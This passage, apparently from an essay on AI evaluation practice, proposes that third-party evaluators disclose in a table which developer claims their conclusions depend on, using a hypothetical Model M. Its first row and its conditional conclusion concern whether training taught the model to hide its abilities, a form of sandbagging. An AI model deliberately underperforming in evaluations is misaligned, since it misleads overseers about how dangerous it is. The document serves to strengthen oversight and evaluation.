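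The table lists the developer's claims that this conclusion depends on. The result from the evaluator's own 60 tasks doesn't need a row, since the evaluator produced it.

| Claim | Source and who produced it | What the evaluator checked | Result | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training didn't teach the model to hide its abilities | Signed answer from the head of training | Read the developer's record of 300 random reward-function inputs, but couldn't draw the sample itself | No chain of thought in the 300; the rest accepted | Every score may be too low, and the conclusion fails |
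| The model solved 30% of the benchmark | Results file from the capability team | Recomputed the score and reran 50 random tasks | 120 of 400 confirmed; 16 of 50 solved in the rerun | The conclusion fails if the true score is 60% or more |
| The supplied tools and settings bring out the model's best performance | Setup guide from the capability team | Tried two other setups on 20 tasks | Neither did better | The scores understate what a skilled user could achieve |
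| A score of 60% marks the start of the danger | Published policy, written by the safety team | Confirmed the publication date and asked for the reasoning | Date confirmed; developer declined to share the reasoning | The score is still right, but shows little about danger |
| Benchmark tasks resemble real research | 50 transcripts that the developer selected | Read all 50 and asked how staff chose them | Model failed in 45; no clear selection rule | The conclusion doesn't extend to real research |
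| The tested checkpoint is the one customers will get | Email from the release team | Nothing, because API access doesn't reveal it | Accepted | The conclusion doesn't cover the released model |

Each row should be specific enough for someone at the developer to recognise a mistake in it. A former employee who reads "Results file from the capability team" would know which document to question, whereas "Information from the company" is too vague.

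The evaluator also has to decide which claims to leave out of the main table. For example, it accepted the developer's word that the benchmark has only 400 tasks, but the developer could have removed some that Model M solved. If the developer removed *x* solved tasks, the true score would be (120 + *x*) / (400 + *x*). It would have had to remove 300 to bring the true score to 60% and change the conclusion. This claim belongs in an appendix with the other minor ones, because a table of 60 rows would make the six that matter hard to find.

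The rerun belongs in the table because it limits how wrong the developer's score could be. The model solved 16 of 50 randomly chosen tasks, so its true success rate is probably between about 21% and 46%. If the true rate were 60%, the chance of a result this low would be less than 1 in 10,000. This assumes that the model performed as well as it could, which is why the row on hidden abilities comes first.

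### Conditional, narrowed or withheld

If the evaluator could not establish a claim, it has to change any conclusion that depends on that claim. It can narrow the conclusion so that it no longer depends on the claim, make it conditional on the claim, or withhold the conclusion.

An evaluator can handle claims about scope by narrowing them. It doesn't know that customers will get the checkpoint it tested, so it should write about "the checkpoint we tested" instead of "Model M". It also doesn't know how well benchmark results carry over to real research, so it should write about the benchmark score. It never saw why the developer chose 60% as its threshold, so it should replace "the developer's threshold for automating AI research" with "the danger level of 60% that the developer published". The evaluator loses little by making these changes, because it never had good evidence for the broader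 claims.

Narrowing can't remove the claim about hidden abilities, which affects the meaning of every score. Here the evaluator needs a condition. The revised conclusion might read:

> If training did not teach Model M to hide its abilities, the checkpoint we tested can score at most 46% on the developer's research benchmark, below the 60% that the developer had published as its danger level. The developer told us that training did not teach the model to do this, but we could not fully verify that. We have not established how well the model does real research.

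Even that wording is too strong. "Can score no more than" implies that the limit would hold even with better tools and settings, but 46% is only the top of a statistical range. "Scored 30%, well below the 60% danger level" would be safer, with the range in the table. Before publication, evaluators should check which row of the table each word of their sentences depends on.

A condition is honest only if the evaluator has reasonable grounds to think it is true. Suppose the evaluator would be 95% sure that Model M is below the danger level if the training claim were true, but only 40% sure if it were false. If the training claim has probability *q*, the evaluator's overall confidence is:

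P(below the danger level) = 0.95*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*)

| Probability that the training claim is true | Confidence with the condition | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 88% | 95% | 88% |
| 60% | 95% | 73% |

Some readers will remember the conclusion but forget the condition. In the top row, that makes them overconfident by about two percentage points, which does little harm. In the bottom row they will be overconfident by 22 points, and since the evaluator can predict this, it should withhold the conclusion. These numbers are invented. The cut-off for withholding a conclusion is a matter of judgement, but the evaluator should choose it before the developer answers any questions, to avoid the temptation to change it later.

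If Model M had solved 29 of the 50 tasks in the rerun, the plausible range would have been about 44% to 71%, and the evaluator would have had to withhold its conclusion and report that it couldn't reproduce the developer's score. If the head of training had refused to sign, or had admitted that an AI grader saw the chain of thought in many of the attempts, the evaluator would have had a specific reason to doubt the condition. It could then have reported its findings in the style of ISRS 4400, stating how many tasks the model solved, on which checkpoint and with which tools, without drawing a conclusion about what the model could do.

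METR has used versions of all three approaches. Its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was conditional, it agreed with only part of Anthropic's August report, and the Hugging Face investigators at first withheld firm conclusions. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR also separated its agreement with the conclusion from its criticism of the argument. Otherwise, Anthropic could have cited METR's agreement as support for a weak argument.

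Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion lapse when a key assumption stops being true. For this to work, someone has to notice the change. The evaluator can't see further training or new tools from outside, so it should ask the developer to report them, along with any correction to the head of training's answer. It should also tell readers that it depends on the developer for these reports.

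### Would the disclosure become boilerplate?

Banks that write fairness opinions were already stating that they had verified nothing before FINRA made them disclose it, and FINRA decided that a single blanket sentence would do. A bank can use the same sentence for every deal, and a shareholder can't learn from it which of the company's forecasts matters most. AI evaluators could easily end up using a similar standard paragraph, saying that they relied on information from the developer and did not independently verify it.

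The abandoned draft of FINRA's rule would have been harder to satisfy with boilerplate because it went category by category. The Model M table goes further by requiring a result and a consequence for each claim. An evaluator can't copy "16 of 50 solved in the rerun" from an earlier report, and can't fill in the last column without thinking about how its argument works. If a sentence in a disclosure could appear unchanged in a report on a different model, it probably belongs in a general description of the evaluator's methods.

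Some repetition is useful, however. If an evaluator asks every developer the same questions about training, readers can compare the answers and notice when one changes. The row on hidden abilities might be marked "accepted" for every model for years. That would be tedious to read, but it would accurately show the field's biggest weakness, and embarrassment might eventually push developers and funders to work on it.

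Readers may not use the table, and someone who reads only a headline won't. Evaluators could test this by giving some readers the conclusion alone and others the conclusion with the table, then asking both groups what would make the conclusion wrong. If the table made no difference to their answers, evaluators should try something shorter, such as a single sentence naming the most important unverified claim.

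### Would it dilute the evaluator's responsibility?

An evaluator that discloses its reliance on a developer's claim might feel less pressure to check it. If the claim turns out to be false, the evaluator can point to the disclosure and say that it warned readers. International auditing standards keep mentions of other people out of the auditor's report for the same reason.

Still, an evaluator that doesn't disclose its reliance on a developer's claims doesn't become responsible for them in any useful sense. Auditors can lose their licences or face lawsuits over work they failed to check, but nobody licenses AI evaluators. METR couldn't have inspected OpenAI's training runs, so leaving OpenAI's assurances out of the report would have made METR look more responsible without making it any better able to find an error.

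ISAE 3000, the standard closest to AI evaluation, allows a practitioner to mention an expert's work in the report, as long as the wording doesn't imply that this reduces the practitioner's own responsibility. An evaluator can similarly state that it is responsible for choosing which claims to accept, for the checks it reports, and for the reasoning that connects the claims to its conclusion. In an American audit divided between firms, the lead auditor has a comparable duty to make sure someone tests how the parts fit together.

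Two rules from the other professions would help stop evaluators from disclosing their reliance on a developer instead of checking its claims. Evaluators could adopt the actuaries' duty to explain why they skipped a check, which would help readers see when the reason was laziness, and the lawyers' rule against relying on a certificate they have good reason to doubt. Under the lawyers' rule, METR could not have accepted Anthropic's original answer about "negligible" pressure on the chain of thought once it had seen contrary evidence, even if it had disclosed its reliance.

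Disclosure also helps outsiders hold the evaluator responsible. If Model M later proves to have hidden its abilities, anyone can look at the first row of the table and ask why the evaluator didn't insist on drawing the sample of reward-function inputs itself. Without the table, they would first have to find out that the evaluator had relied on someone else's sample.

### Would it leak secrets?

Anthropic gives both public safety and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding information, and an evaluator should tell readers which reason applies to each redaction. Most people will accept that a laboratory procedure for making a pathogen has to stay secret, but they may be less sympathetic to a company that hides how fast its models are improving to keep competitors from benefiting.

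Disclosing reliance on evidence usually reveals much less than disclosing the evidence itself. From the first row of the Model M table, a competitor would learn only that the developer has a reward function and that somebody looked at 300 inputs, and neither fact would be of much use. FINRA similarly noted in 2007 that none of its disclosure requirements for fairness opinions would make a bank breach its duties of confidentiality. Evaluators also already classify information by confidentiality. METR (2026) uses six levels, from public to internally siloed, so it could write each row of a disclosure in as much detail as the claim's classification allows.

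The objection is stronger when the description itself would reveal something confidential. If an evaluator wrote that its conclusion depended on "the developer's new method for training without human data", readers would learn that the method exists. METR had this kind of difficulty with some of Anthropic's redactions. The evaluator can use a broader category, such as "a training method", but readers will then understand less. The evaluator and developer should agree on those categories before the work starts, because a developer that already knows the conclusion has a reason to prefer vague ones.

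Another option is to let a trusted body read the full version. The chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's acceleration assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

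Anthropic's refusal is partly understandable, since a parliamentary committee exists largely to make things public. A second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms could more safely read the redacted evidence. It could confirm that the evidence exists, that METR described it fairly and that it supports the conclusion, without publishing any of it. The public would then depend on the judgement of two evaluators instead of one. But the second evaluator would still be reading Anthropic's own figures, so its review would not replace checking them.

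Sometimes naming even the broad category of a developer's claim would reveal too much. The evaluator can then write that its conclusion depends on a developer claim it can't describe, and say whether it verified that claim. If the developer won't allow that sentence, the evaluator should withhold the conclusion, because readers would otherwise think the evaluator had established everything the conclusion depends on.
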